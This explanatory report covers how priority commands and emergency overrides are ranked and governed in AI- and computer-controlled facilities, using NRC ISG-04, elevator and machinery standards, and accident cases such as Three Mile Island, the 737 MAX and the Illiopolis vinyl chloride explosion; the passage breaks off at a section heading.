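# Emergency overrides in AI-controlled facilities: how a priority command can pre-empt human inspection, and how such commands are governed

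## What is a priority command, and how can it get past a human inspection?

Large buildings and industrial plants run mostly on automatic control. Computers compare instrument readings with set limits and open valves, start pumps or move elevators accordingly. Operators have begun to hand parts of this work to AI. The same machine can receive commands from several sources, such as a timetable, a technician or a fire alarm. A priority command is one that the system carries out ahead of, or in place of, the others. An override replaces a decision made by the system or a person with another command. A priority path is the route a priority command takes to the equipment, including any checks along the way.

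Facilities build such paths partly because some emergencies leave no time to ask anyone. Snyder explains in *Cat® EMCP 4 Start Signal Monitoring*, written for the generator maker Caterpillar, that when the mains supply fails, a transfer device detects the loss and sends a start signal to the emergency generator. No person approves the signal. Similarly, the engineering society ASME (2007) requires in its elevator code that a recall signal from a key switch or fire detector send the car nonstop to a set floor. The signal disables the call buttons and also the stop switch inside the car, presumably so that a passenger cannot strand the car in a burning shaft. Facilities also need a fast path because the normal route may be down. For example, the computer on which a manager approves changes can fail in the same outage that the change would repair.

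Human inspection here means either a person working at the machine, such as a technician with an arm inside a pump, or a person reviewing an action before it takes effect, such as an engineer who approves or rejects a proposed change of settings. A command that bypasses the technician can crush them, while one that bypasses the reviewer can harm people who depend on the system, often somewhere else and some time later. Both kinds of inspection are slow, and a priority path saves time partly by skipping slow steps, so its design conflicts with inspection.

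### The layers of a controlled plant

Operational technology means computers that monitor or control physical equipment. NIST, the US standards institute, gives factory controls, building automation and transport systems as examples. At the lowest level, sensors measure things like temperature or the level in a tank. Controllers, which are small industrial computers, use those measurements to switch equipment on and off. At the level above, operators use supervisory systems and screens to watch the process and send their own commands. LMU's *OT Security Notes* (2026), which condense NIST's guide to protecting such systems, list one more layer, the safety instrumented system, which carries out emergency shutdowns. Engineers keep it separate so that a fault in the ordinary controller does not also disable the shutdown.

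The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Hydrogen Sulfide Release at Aghorn Operating Waterflood Station* (2021) describes a small plant in Odessa, Texas, that pumped water back into an oil field. A controller monitored the water level in a tank and started Pump 1 when the level reached a preset mark, then Pump 3 about 15 seconds later. A switch on the control board could be set to "hand", which let a person start the pump, "off", or "automatic", which let the controller run the pump. If a reading went outside its limits, a phone system called the worker on duty. Eight gas detectors had a separate panel with a rooftop beacon and a phone alarm, but this system could only give warnings and could not shut down the process.

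On the evening of October 26, 2019, the controller detected a problem with the oil level in Pump 1. The worker received a phone message that mentioned only a pump malfunction, so he had to drive out and look. He began closing valves with the switch still on "automatic" and the main power on. At some point that night, the pump started by itself. Water carrying hydrogen sulfide, a toxic gas, escaped and killed him, and later his wife, who had come to search for him. The gas alarm did not sound, because some detectors were in test mode and the panel received no signal from the rest. The Board could not establish whether the pump had failed before he arrived or when it started with him beside it. It concluded that the deaths might not have happened if he had cut off the pump's power first.

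This happened on a routine start, without an emergency command. The controller worked from liquid levels and had no input showing that a man was standing at the pump.

### One pump, three commands

An inspection hold, which is an instruction or device that keeps equipment from moving while a person inspects it, supplies that missing information. How well it protects the inspector depends on what the controller does when other commands arrive. For an imaginary cooling-water pump large enough for a person to climb into, a routine start has rank 1, an inspector's hold has rank 2, and an emergency start has rank 3.

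Suppose the controller obeys whichever active command has the highest rank, with routine starts ranked 1, inspection holds 2 and emergency starts 3. At 9:00 a routine start arrives, and the pump runs because no other command is active. At 10:00 an inspector places a hold, the pump stops, and the inspector climbs in. At 10:20 a temperature sensor elsewhere in the plant triggers an emergency start. This outranks the hold, so the pump runs with the inspector inside, even though nothing has malfunctioned. Five minutes later the temperature drops and the emergency start lapses. The hold is again the highest-ranked command, so the pump stops, but too late to protect the inspector.

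Now suppose the hold is a lock that blocks every start, in practice often a padlock on the power switch. The pump cannot run while the hold is on, so the emergency start at twenty past ten has no effect. The inspector is unhurt, but the plant has no cooling until somebody reaches the inspector, the inspector climbs out and the hold comes off. If that takes fifteen minutes and the process can go only five without cooling, the lock has protected the inspector but endangered others.

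| Design | Emergency start arrives during a hold | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Highest rank wins | Pump runs | A person inside can be injured or killed |
| Hold is a lock | Pump stays still | Pump is unavailable until someone removes the hold |

Three commands, each present or absent, make eight combinations. The two designs behave differently only in the two combinations where a hold and an emergency start are present together. A plant can therefore run for years, and pass every test that omits those two combinations, without anyone on site knowing which design it has.

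Ranked commands are common in building control. The OPC Foundation's *Terms used from BACnet standard* explains that BACnet, a widely used standard for building equipment, gives each controllable value 16 slots, and the value in the highest-priority slot takes effect. Unlike in the pump example, 1 is the highest rank. Beckhoff's *Priority controller*, a guide to the company's own BACnet software, lists default ranks of 1 for life safety, 5 for critical equipment control such as frost protection, and 7 for a person operating the equipment at the control cabinet. Installers can change these defaults, and a person at the cabinet is not inside the pump. Still, if a technician stops a pump at the cabinet and relies on it staying off, frost protection can restart it.

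A hold can also cause trouble by staying in force after an operator tries to release it. At the Zion nuclear plant in September 1981, according to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Information Notice No. 82-01* (1982), low water in the steam generators started the emergency feedwater pumps, as it should have. An operator stopped them by turning their switch to a lock-out position. When the operator later tried to restart the pumps, they would not start. An earlier wiring change had created an unintended current path that kept the start circuit from resetting, and the plant had never fully tested the altered circuit. Staff recovered one pump by briefly disconnecting its circuit breaker. The plant was already cooling down for refueling, and nobody was harmed.

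Under ASME's elevator code, inspection control takes precedence over fire recall, and a continuous alarm sounds where the inspector is working. The inspector keeps control of the car until he or she releases it. The New York City Department of Buildings' *2014 Construction Codes Update Pages* extended the rule in 2015 to a new mode in which elevators evacuate a building's occupants. New York City's *Emergency operation and signaling devices* later replaced that text with one based on a newer edition of the code. Giving inspection priority means firefighters must do without the car until the inspector reacts. That seems reasonable with one alert person at the controls, but less so with a crew spread across a noisy plant. For a car that has an attendant and is parked away from the recall floor, ASME chose a compromise in which the signal comes on and the recall takes over 10 to 30 seconds later.

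### Four ways past an inspection

Outranking is only the most visible way for a priority path to defeat an inspection. There are four:

1. The command outranks the hold, as the emergency start did at the pump.
2. The command reaches the equipment by a route that runs around the check.
3. Software accepts its own record, such as an entry marked "isolated" or "approved", as if that record were the check.
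4. The sender, for instance a program running under a manager's account, inherits an exemption that somebody meant for a person.

An accident at a US government laboratory in Idaho illustrates the danger of relying on software's record. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Type A Accident Investigation Board Report* (1998), thirteen workers were preparing electrical equipment for maintenance in a building with a carbon dioxide fire system. The gas puts out fires by displacing the air, at concentrations that also kill people. At the briefing, an operator asked whether they should remove the electric control heads from the gas cylinders, which would have physically isolated the system. The operator was told that disabling the alarm panel electronically would prevent any discharge. Site procedures had required physical lockout since 1982, and crews had locked out the gas in that building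 twice earlier in the year.

Staff disabled the panel at 5:44 p.m. At 6:11, seconds after an operator opened the last of eight circuit breakers, the gas discharged without any alarm. Eight people groped their way out, five collapsed inside, and one of the five died. The investigators attributed the discharge to an accidental activation of the control heads, possibly by an electrical transient. There was no fire and nobody had ordered a discharge, so the accident does not show how often genuine emergency commands override holds. It does show that the cylinders could discharge while the panel was disabled, although the crew had relied on the disabled panel to prevent this.

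The warning that elevator attendants get was missing too. The design included an alarm 25 seconds before discharge, but nobody had installed it, and a separate 30-second alarm did not work. The rescuers' breathing apparatus was in a van behind an electric garage door, which would not open because the maintenance work had cut the power and the emergency generator's automatic start was disabled. The door's manual chain did not work either. Getting the generator running took about five minutes, and meanwhile colleagues held their breath and went into the gas to pull people out.

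Inherited exemptions are harder to find in accident reports, but they are possible. Siemens' *Command Priorities and Priority Arrays* describes a scheme in which users and applications can issue commands at any rank their user privileges allow. Rank 8 is named "Manual Operator", but a command at that rank shows only that its sender had permission to use it, not that a person made a decision. If an installer gives a scheduling program a senior operator's login, the program gets the operator's ranks too. This is an inference from how the permissions work, and neither the Texas nor the Idaho accident was caused this way.

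### Stop commands and start commands

Most machines have a safe state, in which they do the least harm, and for most of them this means standing still without power. A mistaken stop then interrupts production, while a mistaken start, or a change of speed or pressure, puts energy into a machine whose surroundings the sender often cannot see. This is a reason to let almost anyone stop a machine quickly and to make starting one harder.

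Standards for emergency stops follow this reasoning. The international standards body ISO (1996) required that the emergency stop "shall override all other functions" in every operating mode. iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*, a summary of the 2015 edition, adds that a single human action must trigger the stop, that the stop must last until someone deliberately resets it, and that the reset must not restart the machine, which takes a separate command. A customer of Pilz, which sells safety equipment, asked whether a control center could reset the emergency stops of several machines at once. The company answered that only a person may reset a stop, and only at the device where it began, presumably so that the person can look for anyone still in danger.

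Old start commands are a particular hazard because they can remain active after a stop. An engineer writing in Control Design described an underground drilling machine whose programmer had used a latched output, which stays on until something clears it. After an emergency stop, the hydraulic motor restarted by itself, and a hose flexed and struck the operator. Similarly, the US workplace-safety regulator OSHA (1999) says that a machine that restarts automatically when power returns after a cut would be a recognized hazard in many circumstances. The imaginary pump has this fault in both its designs. The routine start from nine o'clock is still present when the inspector lifts the hold, so the pump runs at once, even if a second inspector is still inside. A stricter controller would cancel every waiting start when a hold goes on and require a new one afterward.

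Stopping is not always the safe choice, and the emergency-stop standard excludes machines where a stop would not reduce the risk. In December 1980, staff at a nuclear plant found during a routine test that they could stop two emergency feedwater pumps from the control console despite a signal that water in the steam generators was very low. The plant reported this as a defect in the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Licensee Event Report* (1981), because those pumps need to keep running in an emergency. Nuclear plants use a dedicated device, the priority module, to settle such conflicts. Fire recall also gives an elevator's movement priority over a stop, but ASME lets it override only the stop switches inside the car and keeps the other required stop switches working.

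It is therefore better to sort commands by whether they move equipment toward its safe state than by whether they are called "stop" or "start". A command toward the safe state can go through with few checks, but a command away from it, or one that changes the limits the controller uses to judge safety, needs a person or device to confirm first that nobody is in the way. The Idaho gas system fits neither group. Discharging the gas protects an empty building but can kill people in an occupied one, so any ranking that ignores whether people are inside will sometimes be wrong.

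## Which command should win when several reach the same machine?

Ranking commands by whether they lead toward the safe state resolves only part of the conflict. Someone still has to define the safe state for each machine, and some piece of equipment has to apply the ranking correctly when commands arrive within the same second. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gave unusually detailed guidance on this in *Highly-Integrated Control Rooms—Communications Issues* (2007), which engineers call ISG-04. The 2009 revision left the ranking rules unchanged.

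The guidance concerns control rooms where screens and keyboards replace panels of switches and gauges. On a panel, each pump has its own physically separate switch. A workstation sends every command through the same display and processor, so the NRC treats it as a single device, however many machines it controls. One faulty program on the workstation could send wrong commands to a large part of the plant.

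### How a priority module chooses

A priority module receives commands for one piece of safety equipment, such as a pump motor or a motorized valve, and passes on the highest-ranked one. For example, a pump that supplies emergency cooling water might take commands from four sources. The plant's ordinary control computer starts and stops it for routine running, and an operator can do the same from a screen. The safety system, which must meet much stricter standards, starts the pump when it measures dangerously low water. A backup system of a different design sends the same start command in case the safety system fails.

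Suppose the ordinary computer is sending a stop command when the safety system sends a start command. The module's fixed ranking puts the start first, so the module passes it to the motor and blocks the stop. If an operator then clicks "stop" on the ordinary screen, the module blocks that too. Once the safety system confirms that the water is back at its proper level, a reset can clear the start command and let routine commands reach the pump again.

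Much of the design follows from having a backup source. Nuclear plants duplicate their safety equipment in separate groups called divisions, so that a failure in one leaves the others working. But if every division runs the same program, one programming error can disable them all, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The backup's signal therefore has to join the circuit after the main digital system, where a fault in that system cannot affect it, and the module that combines the two signals should not run in software that could share the fault. Otherwise the same error that disabled the safety system could also discard the backup's command.

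### The rules in ISG-04

The NRC says that commands from the safety system that send equipment to its safe state "must always have the highest priority and must override all other commands". A command that only cancels the safe-state command, and supports no safety function of its own, has lower priority even if it comes from a safety channel, and other commands may override it. The NRC had in mind a common-cause failure that wrongly drives equipment out of its safe state.

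Once the safety system has started a protective action, the module must also ensure that no command, condition or failure outside its own division interrupts the action before it is complete. Without this rule, a pump could start on a safety signal and stop a few seconds later because another computer had sent a routine stop command.

A non-safety station, such as an ordinary control-room screen, may operate safety equipment only through the priority module, and it must not affect that equipment while it is performing its safety function. The station may not suppress a safety function, and may bypass one only when the affected division's own logic has determined that a bypass is acceptable. The safety system itself must enforce these limits, so that a fault in the station cannot remove them.

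Similarly, a non-safety screen may reset the command if the safety system has all the information it needs to determine that its job is done. If an operator has to judge that, the NRC does not accept a reset from outside the division, because nothing would then protect the plant from an accidental or mistaken reset.

| Conflict at the module | Result under ISG-04 |
|---|---|
| Safety start against routine stop | The start goes through |
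| Stop from an ordinary screen during a safety action | The module blocks the stop |
| Safety-channel command that only cancels the safe state | Ranks lower, and other commands may override it |
| Reset from an ordinary screen where an operator must judge | Not acceptable |

The two editions differ on how far operators may rely on ordinary screens in an accident. In 2007 the NRC barred those screens from any function needed for plant safety. It worried that operators would have to switch to less familiar controls just when they needed to act fast, and that ordinary displays might show outdated readings without warning. In 2009 it allowed the screens as a supplement, provided operators can perform every safety function without them and confirm that each action has had its effect. The NRC may have allowed this because people under stress tend to reach for the controls they use every day.

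Commands from these workstations require two deliberate actions, such as a click and then a "yes" when asked whether to proceed. The NRC says that the second action protects against spurious commands and that operator error needs stricter measures. A confirmation box catches a stray touch, but an operator who has misread the situation will confirm the wrong command as readily as the right one.

Engineers sometimes need to change the settings of a safety system, such as the water level at which it acts. They can do this from a workstation only through a tightly controlled exchange of data between two processors, or while the channel is out of service. The workstation must also be physically unable to change more than one division at a time. Engineers can meet this requirement by unplugging a cable, or by using a key switch that opens the circuit or blocks the signal through a simple gate containing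 no software. The NRC does not accept a disconnection that relies on software. This rule applies only to workstations that alter safety settings, but its logic seems to apply more widely, because a program that can disconnect a line can usually reconnect it through an error or an intrusion.

Ranking commands also depends on messages arriving intact. The NRC lists a dozen ways this can fail, including messages that arrive late, twice, in the wrong order or from an unknown sender. For this reason, the processor that performs the safety function never waits for replies or accepts interruptions from outside its division. If a fire or flood drives the crew out of the control room, a separate switch has to disable the workstations so that damaged circuits cannot start or stop equipment.

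### A valve with no single safe position

The NRC's own example of a conflict that no fixed ranking settles is a containment isolation valve in an auxiliary feedwater line. The containment is the strong building around the reactor. Auxiliary feedwater, the emergency supply that the operators at Zion had trouble restarting, flows to the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. If the normal water supply fails, the valve must be open, or the reactor loses a main route for removing heat. If a steam pipe from one generator breaks inside the containment, the valve to that generator must close, because more water would make more steam and raise the pressure in the building.

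If "open" outranks "close", the plant copes with the lost supply but keeps sending water to the break. If "close" outranks "open", the plant limits the break but can cut off its own cooling, even on a false signal. A designer can make the choice depend on another reading, such as the pressure in each steam generator, which drops in the broken one. That works as long as the sensor reading is right.

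ISG-04 does not settle which command should win, because the NRC regarded the choice as a matter of plant design, outside the scope of the guidance. The NRC asked applicants to explain their ranking in detail so that its reviewers could refer it to specialists in the system concerned. Applicants must also show that the module applies the ranking correctly, and that the plant's safety analysis covers cases where the equipment fails to run or runs when it should not. A module can therefore apply its ranking correctly even when that ranking is wrong for a particular accident.

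### Testing every combination

The NRC asks for a test of every possible combination of inputs, with a check of every output, to show that a priority module applies its ranking. Each on/off input doubles the number of tests, so a module with $n$ inputs needs $2^n$ tests. A rig that tried a thousand combinations a second would take about 17 minutes to test twenty inputs, 12 days to test thirty, and nearly 35 years to test forty.

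Memory greatly increases the number of tests. If a module's response depends on what came before, the NRC also asks for tests of all possible sequences of inputs. A latched output, like the one that restarted the drilling machine after an emergency stop, is memory of this kind. With ten on/off inputs and a response that depends on the last three combinations, there are 1,024 × 1,024 × 1,024 sequences, or just over a billion. An applicant who finds this impractical has to say which tests are missing and justify leaving them out.

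The requirement pushes designers to keep the module small. They can ignore unused inputs if the circuit forces those to a fixed value. If a program generates the tests, people must verify the sequences and results by hand. Technicians can change the module's stored logic only by physically replacing the memory device, so nobody can alter a tested module over the network. At the imaginary pump, such a test would have shown which of the two designs the plant had.

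The NRC wrote these rules for conventional logic, so applying them to a learned controller, whose behavior comes from training on data, is an inference. Such a controller usually reads continuous quantities like temperature and pressure. Just four instruments that each report one of 4,096 values, which is common for industrial sensors, have about 281 trillion combinations, and the rig described earlier would need some 8,900 years to test them all. Conventional controllers read continuous quantities too, but engineers can inspect their logic. If that logic starts a pump at 80 degrees, tests just below and just above 80 cover most of what matters. A trained network has no list of thresholds to inspect, and good results at the tested points do not guarantee good behavior between them.

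A network's consistency does not help much either. The NRC's draft *Guidance for the Power, Instrumentation, and Control Portions of Safety Systems* (2025) defines a predictable system partly as one in which the same input signals always produce the same output signals. A trained network that no longer changes can meet that part of the definition, although nobody knows how it will respond to an untested combination of inputs. A network that keeps learning while in service would not meet even that part.

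It is probably sensible to treat a learned controller as one more non-safety source of commands. It can request "open" or "close", and the priority module ranks the request below any safety command. The module receives only one or two on/off signals from the controller, however complicated the calculation behind them, so engineers can still test the module in full. The same arrangement would work for an AI agent that issues commands. However, it protects the facility only where a safety command outranks the controller's. If a hazard has no sensor, or if the ranking is wrong, as it can be for the feedwater valve, the controller's command goes through.

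### The guidance after 2023

The NRC lists ISG-04 as closed and says it incorporated the guidance into Regulatory Guide 1.152, Revision 4, in July 2023. That revision, *Criteria for Programmable Digital Devices in Safety-Related Systems of Nuclear Power Plants* (2023), endorses, with some exceptions, a 2016 standard on programmable devices from the engineering association IEEE. Plants need not follow the guide. It describes one way of meeting the regulations that NRC staff will accept, and an applicant may justify another.

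The regulations themselves require new applicants to meet the 1991 edition of IEEE 603, a general standard for nuclear safety systems. In December 2025 the NRC's *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025) proposed adopting the 2018 edition for new reactor applications and for amendments to existing licenses. The 2018 edition adds a clause on common-cause failure, but the NRC would make only the clause's first sentence mandatory. That sentence requires designers to address common-cause failures that could degrade or defeat a safety function. The requirement supports keeping some priority modules out of shared software, but it does not change which command ranks highest. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) listed October 30, 2026 as the planned publication date for the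 final rule.

A separate overhaul, which the NRC began after an executive order in May 2025, could matter more. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes a July 2026 proposal that combines 17 measures. The NRC's chairman expected the commission to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. According to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp*, one measure would let licensees request a broader range of alternatives to the codes and standards in the regulations, which include IEEE 603. An applicant could then presumably propose another way to protect a safety action from interruption without a formal exemption, though the NRC would still have to agree.

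*Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (Hale, 2026) lists ten changes that the NRC proposed in September. They include more flexibility in licensing control-room staff, but none concerns command priority. The NRC has also proposed a way to license very small reactors and asked for comments on remote and autonomous operation, according to the National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*. A reactor with nobody at its console would have no operator to perform the two deliberate actions, so more would depend on how the module ranks commands.

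### Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX

ISG-04 is largely meant to prevent interference with automatic safety commands. That was the right concern at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. On March 28, 1979, a relief valve opened on top of the pressurizer, a tank that keeps the reactor's cooling water under pressure. The valve then stuck open, and water escaped. A control-room light suggested that the valve had closed, but the light responded to the closing command, not to the valve's actual position.

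About two minutes into the Three Mile Island accident, emergency pumps started automatically and began pouring some 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the reactor system. The operators saw the water level rising in the pressurizer, a tank they had been trained not to let fill up. But the system as a whole was losing water, and the open valve at the top of the pressurizer was drawing what remained into the tank. Within a few minutes the operators stopped one pump and cut the other back to less than 100 gallons a minute. No one closed off the leak for more than two hours, and about half of the core melted. The presidential commission that investigated, chaired by John Kemeny, concluded that the accident would have been "a relatively insignificant incident" if the emergency cooling had stayed on.

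Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had already cut back the same kind of system in 1977 after a similar valve failure, while the reactor was at low power, without serious damage. An engineer at the company that built both reactors had asked it to send plants clearer instructions, but it had not done so by the time of the accident.

The ISG-04 rules would probably not have stopped the Pennsylvania operators, because they acted deliberately and would have clicked "yes" on any confirmation. IEEE 603 requires a protective action to run to completion but also lets operators intervene deliberately. In April 1979 the NRC restricted the grounds for intervening. It told plants of this make to leave the injection running until they met stated conditions, such as water temperatures at least 50 degrees Fahrenheit below boiling. Operators could still cancel the automatic command, but they needed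 evidence that the reactor had enough water, and the pressurizer level alone was no longer sufficient.

On the Boeing 737 MAX, the automatic command should have lost. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the wing met the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two sensors for that angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the sensor in use read far too high, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until each aircraft crashed. The two crashes killed 346 people.

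The pilots' commands nominally had priority over MCAS. Their electric trim switches, which move the same tail surface, interrupted it immediately. But about five seconds after a pilot released the switch, MCAS could act again, moving the tail by up to 2.5 degrees each time. The Lion Air crew countered it more than twenty times before they lost control. A low-priority command that repeats automatically can therefore override a high-priority one that a person has to keep renewing, and a table ranking the commands would not show this.

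Boeing had also removed or weakened other ways of stopping MCAS. On earlier 737s, pilots could stop automatic nose-down trim by pulling back on the control column, but Boeing disabled this for MCAS. Two switches could cut power to the trim motor, and the Ethiopian crew used them. That also disabled the pilots' own electric trim, leaving them with a hand wheel they could not turn against the force of the air at that speed. They appear to have switched the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

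When the US Federal Aviation Administration let the aircraft fly again in November 2020, it required several limits on the command:

- The software compares both sensors, and if they differ too much it disables MCAS for the rest of the flight.
- MCAS acts only once each time the sensors detect a high angle.
- MCAS can never move the tail so far that pilots cannot control the nose by pulling on the column alone.

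Pilots also had to train on MCAS failures in a simulator. These limits made wrong commands less likely and less harmful, but they did not change the ranking of commands, since MCAS can still move the tail without a pilot's approval.

The aircraft is more like the feedwater valve than the emergency pump, because neither the aircraft's controls nor the valve has a position that is safe in every situation. Pouring water into a leaking reactor is usually safe, so a rule that protects the pump will be right in most accidents. Pushing an aircraft's nose down prevents a stall at altitude but causes a crash near the ground. In cases like this, limiting how far and how often a command can act is probably more useful than ranking the commands.

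### Should the human or the machine rank higher?

On machines, the emergency stop is a human command that outranks all others. ISO 13850, the current standard for it, adds that the stop must not impair devices for releasing trapped people. The stop cuts the power either immediately or after a controlled halt. It takes one action, whereas an ordinary command from a nuclear workstation needs two, which makes sense because a stray command in a nuclear plant could interrupt cooling and not just production. Under ISO 13850, manufacturers may use the stop to supplement guards and other protection but not to replace them.

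An emergency stop gives the human final authority only to stop the machine. Atkins (2009), in *Driver Override for Safety-Critical Vehicles and Networks*, proposed a broader division of authority for vehicles. The human operator has final authority until the risk becomes grave, when the automation overrides the operator solely to return the vehicle to a safe state. The automation must continually monitor the vehicle, predict near-term risk, work out a response and warn the operator if there is time. It acts only at the last moment, for instance when an aircraft is about to fly into a mountain.

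Atkins's rule would have kept the water flowing at Three Mile Island. It is harder to defend in the case of the 737 MAX, because the faulty sensor indicated a serious risk and the software responded to it. MCAS arguably went beyond what was strictly necessary by activating repeatedly, and the limits of 2020 bring it closer to the rule. But even a single override at the last moment depends on a correct estimate of the risk, and operators usually overrule the automation because they think its estimate is wrong.

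One argument for ranking the machine higher is that it reacts in seconds and does not get confused by alarms, more than a hundred of which went off in the first minutes at Three Mile Island. People also tend to settle on an explanation and read later evidence to fit it. An argument for ranking people higher is that they can use evidence that no designer connected to the controls. The pilots of the two lost aircraft, for example, had a second set of instruments and a view out of the window. Software also repeats its mistakes, since every 737 MAX had the same single-sensor design, but people can too. The operators in Ohio and Pennsylvania made the same mistake, probably because they had learned the same rule about the pressurizer.

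Priority should depend on how often each side is right when they disagree, which can differ greatly from how reliable each is in general. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a real danger arises on one flight in 100,000 and the automatic system always detects it, but its sensor gives a false alarm on one flight in 1,000. In 100,000 flights, the system will issue about 100 false commands and one correct one. A pilot who overrides every command without looking at the instruments will be right 99 percent of the time, so in this case the pilot should rank higher.

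If the system acts only when a second sensor agrees, and that sensor fails just as often but independently, both will give a false alarm on the same flight only once in a million flights. In 100,000 flights, there will then be one real command and, on average, a tenth of a false one. About 91 percent of the automatic commands are now correct, so there is a good case for ranking them above a pilot who has only a few seconds to judge, even though nothing about the pilot has changed. This result depends heavily on the sensors failing independently. A shared fault, such as ice on both, would bring back many of the false alarms.

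The same calculation is hard for real emergencies, because they are rare and a plant may never have one of a given kind. Its engineers can count false alarms, which are frequent enough to measure, but usually have to estimate how often the real danger will occur and how well the operators would handle it.

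## Who may order an override, and who has to be present?

Ranking commands by priority determines which one takes effect, but not who may send the top-ranked command or unplug the device that does the ranking. Most facilities have a written rule for this that names a job, such as shift supervisor. The rule can require that person to approve the override, to stand at the equipment while it happens, or both. At a plastics plant in Illiopolis, Illinois, the rule required only approval. On April 23, 2004, a worker there bypassed a safety device without asking for approval, and five people died. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Vinyl Chloride Monomer Explosion* (2007) gives the fullest account.

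### The emergency air hose at Illiopolis

Formosa Plastics had bought the plant from Borden Chemical in 2002. The plant made PVC by heating vinyl chloride, a highly flammable chemical that causes cancer, in pressurized reactors. After each batch, a worker emptied the reactor, cleaned its walls with a power washer, and opened a valve at the bottom to let the wash water run into the floor drains. Opening that valve on a reactor with a batch in it would pour vinyl chloride into the building. To prevent this, an interlock (a device that blocks an action unless a set condition is met) kept the valve shut whenever the reactor's pressure was above 10 psi (pounds per square inch).

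Borden had also planned for an emergency in which the bottom valve had to open under pressure. The reaction gives off heat, and if cooling fails, the pressure can climb until a relief device vents the contents to the open air. Operators would first cool the reactor, add a chemical that slows the reaction, and vent some pressure by hand. If that failed, they would open the bottom valve and connect the reactor to an empty one, to give the contents more room and mix in the chemical. By then the pressure would be well above 10 psi, so the interlock would keep the valve shut. Borden therefore provided an emergency air hose. Compressed air moved the valve, and quick-connect fittings let an operator unplug it from its controller and plug in the hose, which opened the valve at any pressure.

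At about 10:30 p.m. on the night of the accident, a worker was cleaning reactor D306 while every other reactor in that part of the plant was making PVC. He had washed D306 from the upper floor and gone downstairs to drain it. The Board concluded that he probably went by mistake to D310, which stood in the same position in a different group of four. The drain valve there opened, but the bottom valve did not because D310 was at about 70 psi. He probably thought that the valve had jammed on a reactor full of wash water, and he connected the hose.

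About 15,000 pounds of vinyl chloride escaped. The operators upstairs did not know about the hose. They saw the pressure falling and stayed to vent the reactor, probably because they thought the leak was an equipment failure. The cloud exploded within about five minutes. Four people died that night and a fifth died two weeks later. About 150 neighbors had to leave their homes, and the plant never reopened.

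The worker was among the dead, so the Board reconstructed his actions from the survivors' accounts and the state of the equipment. Investigators found the valve's normal air lines disconnected and the emergency hose attached, so there is little doubt that he used the bypass. His reason for using it is inferred, but the inference is strong because D306 was one step away from draining.

The interlock had worked, and the stuck valve was one of the few signs downstairs that D310 was running. The control panels had reactor numbers and lamps for the valve positions, but according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Issues Final Report and Safety Video on Formosa Plastics Explosion* (2007), no gauge or light on that floor showed a reactor's operating status. Operators there did not normally carry radios, so asking why a valve would not open meant climbing the stairs, which was farther to go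 than the hose.

### Authorizing and witnessing

The emergency procedure required a supervisor to authorize use of the hose but did not require the supervisor to watch. The shift supervisor, who survived, said that the worker neither asked for permission nor told anyone what he had done.

If he had asked, he would have said that the bottom valve on D306 was stuck, and the supervisor, knowing that D306 was due for draining, could reasonably have agreed. A more suspicious supervisor might have wondered why an interlock would hold a valve shut on an empty reactor. Still, the approval would have been for D306, while the hose was attached to D310. A supervisor standing at the valve could have read the number on the panel. Someone who only authorizes an override can judge whether the request makes sense, but a witness can also check that it matches the machine.

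A witness who follows the worker to the wrong reactor may share the mistake. At Illiopolis, a better witness might have been someone upstairs with a radio, reading D310's pressure while the worker stood at the valve. Formosa's three other PVC plants gave workers on the lower level radios or an intercom.

Borden had known about the weakness for twelve years. In 1992 a team analyzing the plant's hazards recommended that nobody bypass an interlock without "direct hands-on approval and witnessing of operating supervision". It also recommended replacing the hose with a system that needed a supervisor's key. Borden did neither, and the Board could not find out why, partly because the fire had destroyed much of the paperwork. In 1999 a second team considered what would happen if someone emptied a running reactor by mistake, which had already happened at least once. It foresaw fire and injuries,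 but accepted the interlock, procedures and training as sufficient. Neither team examined the cleaning procedure, in which a worker routinely opens bottom valves.

Borden required a shift supervisor's authorization but not their presence, because the supervisor might not be able to come quickly. That is a serious argument, since a runaway reaction leaves little time to act. But the emergency transfer was meant to keep the pressure too low to open the relief device, which would have caused a release that the company had to report to the authorities. If the supervisor had come too late, the chemical would probably have been released outdoors through that device, which was built for the purpose. Misuse of the hose released the same chemical inside an enclosed building with people in it, so not requiring the supervisor's presence seems to have guarded against the smaller harm.

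The change of owner made approval harder to get. Under Borden, each area had a group leader, an experienced hourly worker who knew how to bypass the interlock and, more importantly, when. A puzzled operator would have asked the group leader first, and the group leader could usually get the shift supervisor's permission. Formosa abolished the position on the day it took over, without formally studying the effect on safety, and left a single shift supervisor responsible for the whole plant. The rule itself did not change, since Borden had not required a witness either.

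In February 2004, about two months before the explosion, an operator used the hose without authorization and emptied a running reactor into another tank, which vented vinyl chloride to the air. Formosa retrained its operators, reminding them that they needed a supervisor's approval, and its investigators recommended redesigning the bypass by April 1. Staff met several times but could not agree on a design, and the explosion came 22 days after the deadline.

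The Board could not establish whether the worker who died had received the retraining, and it might not have helped him. The approval rule depended on workers recognizing the hazard, because it belonged to a procedure for runaway reactions. He had mistaken one reactor for another and believed he was draining water, so he had no reason to think the rule applied.

Chemical engineers use layer of protection analysis to count the independent safeguards between a mistake and an accident. The Board thought the interlock would probably not have counted as one, because its bypass was easy to use and left no trace. The approval rule would not have counted either, because it relied on the same people whose errors it was supposed to catch.

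An example with invented numbers shows how much an open bypass can raise the risk of a release. Suppose a worker goes to the wrong reactor once every two years and the interlock fails to hold the valve shut once in 100 times. A release then happens about once in 200 years. If workers who find the valve shut use the hose to open it one time in ten, the valve opens in about 11 of every 100 visits to the wrong reactor, and a release happens about every 18 years. Buying an interlock that never fails would only lengthen that to 20 years. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the hose, so the money is better spent on a lock for it.

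### Two keys at Delaware City

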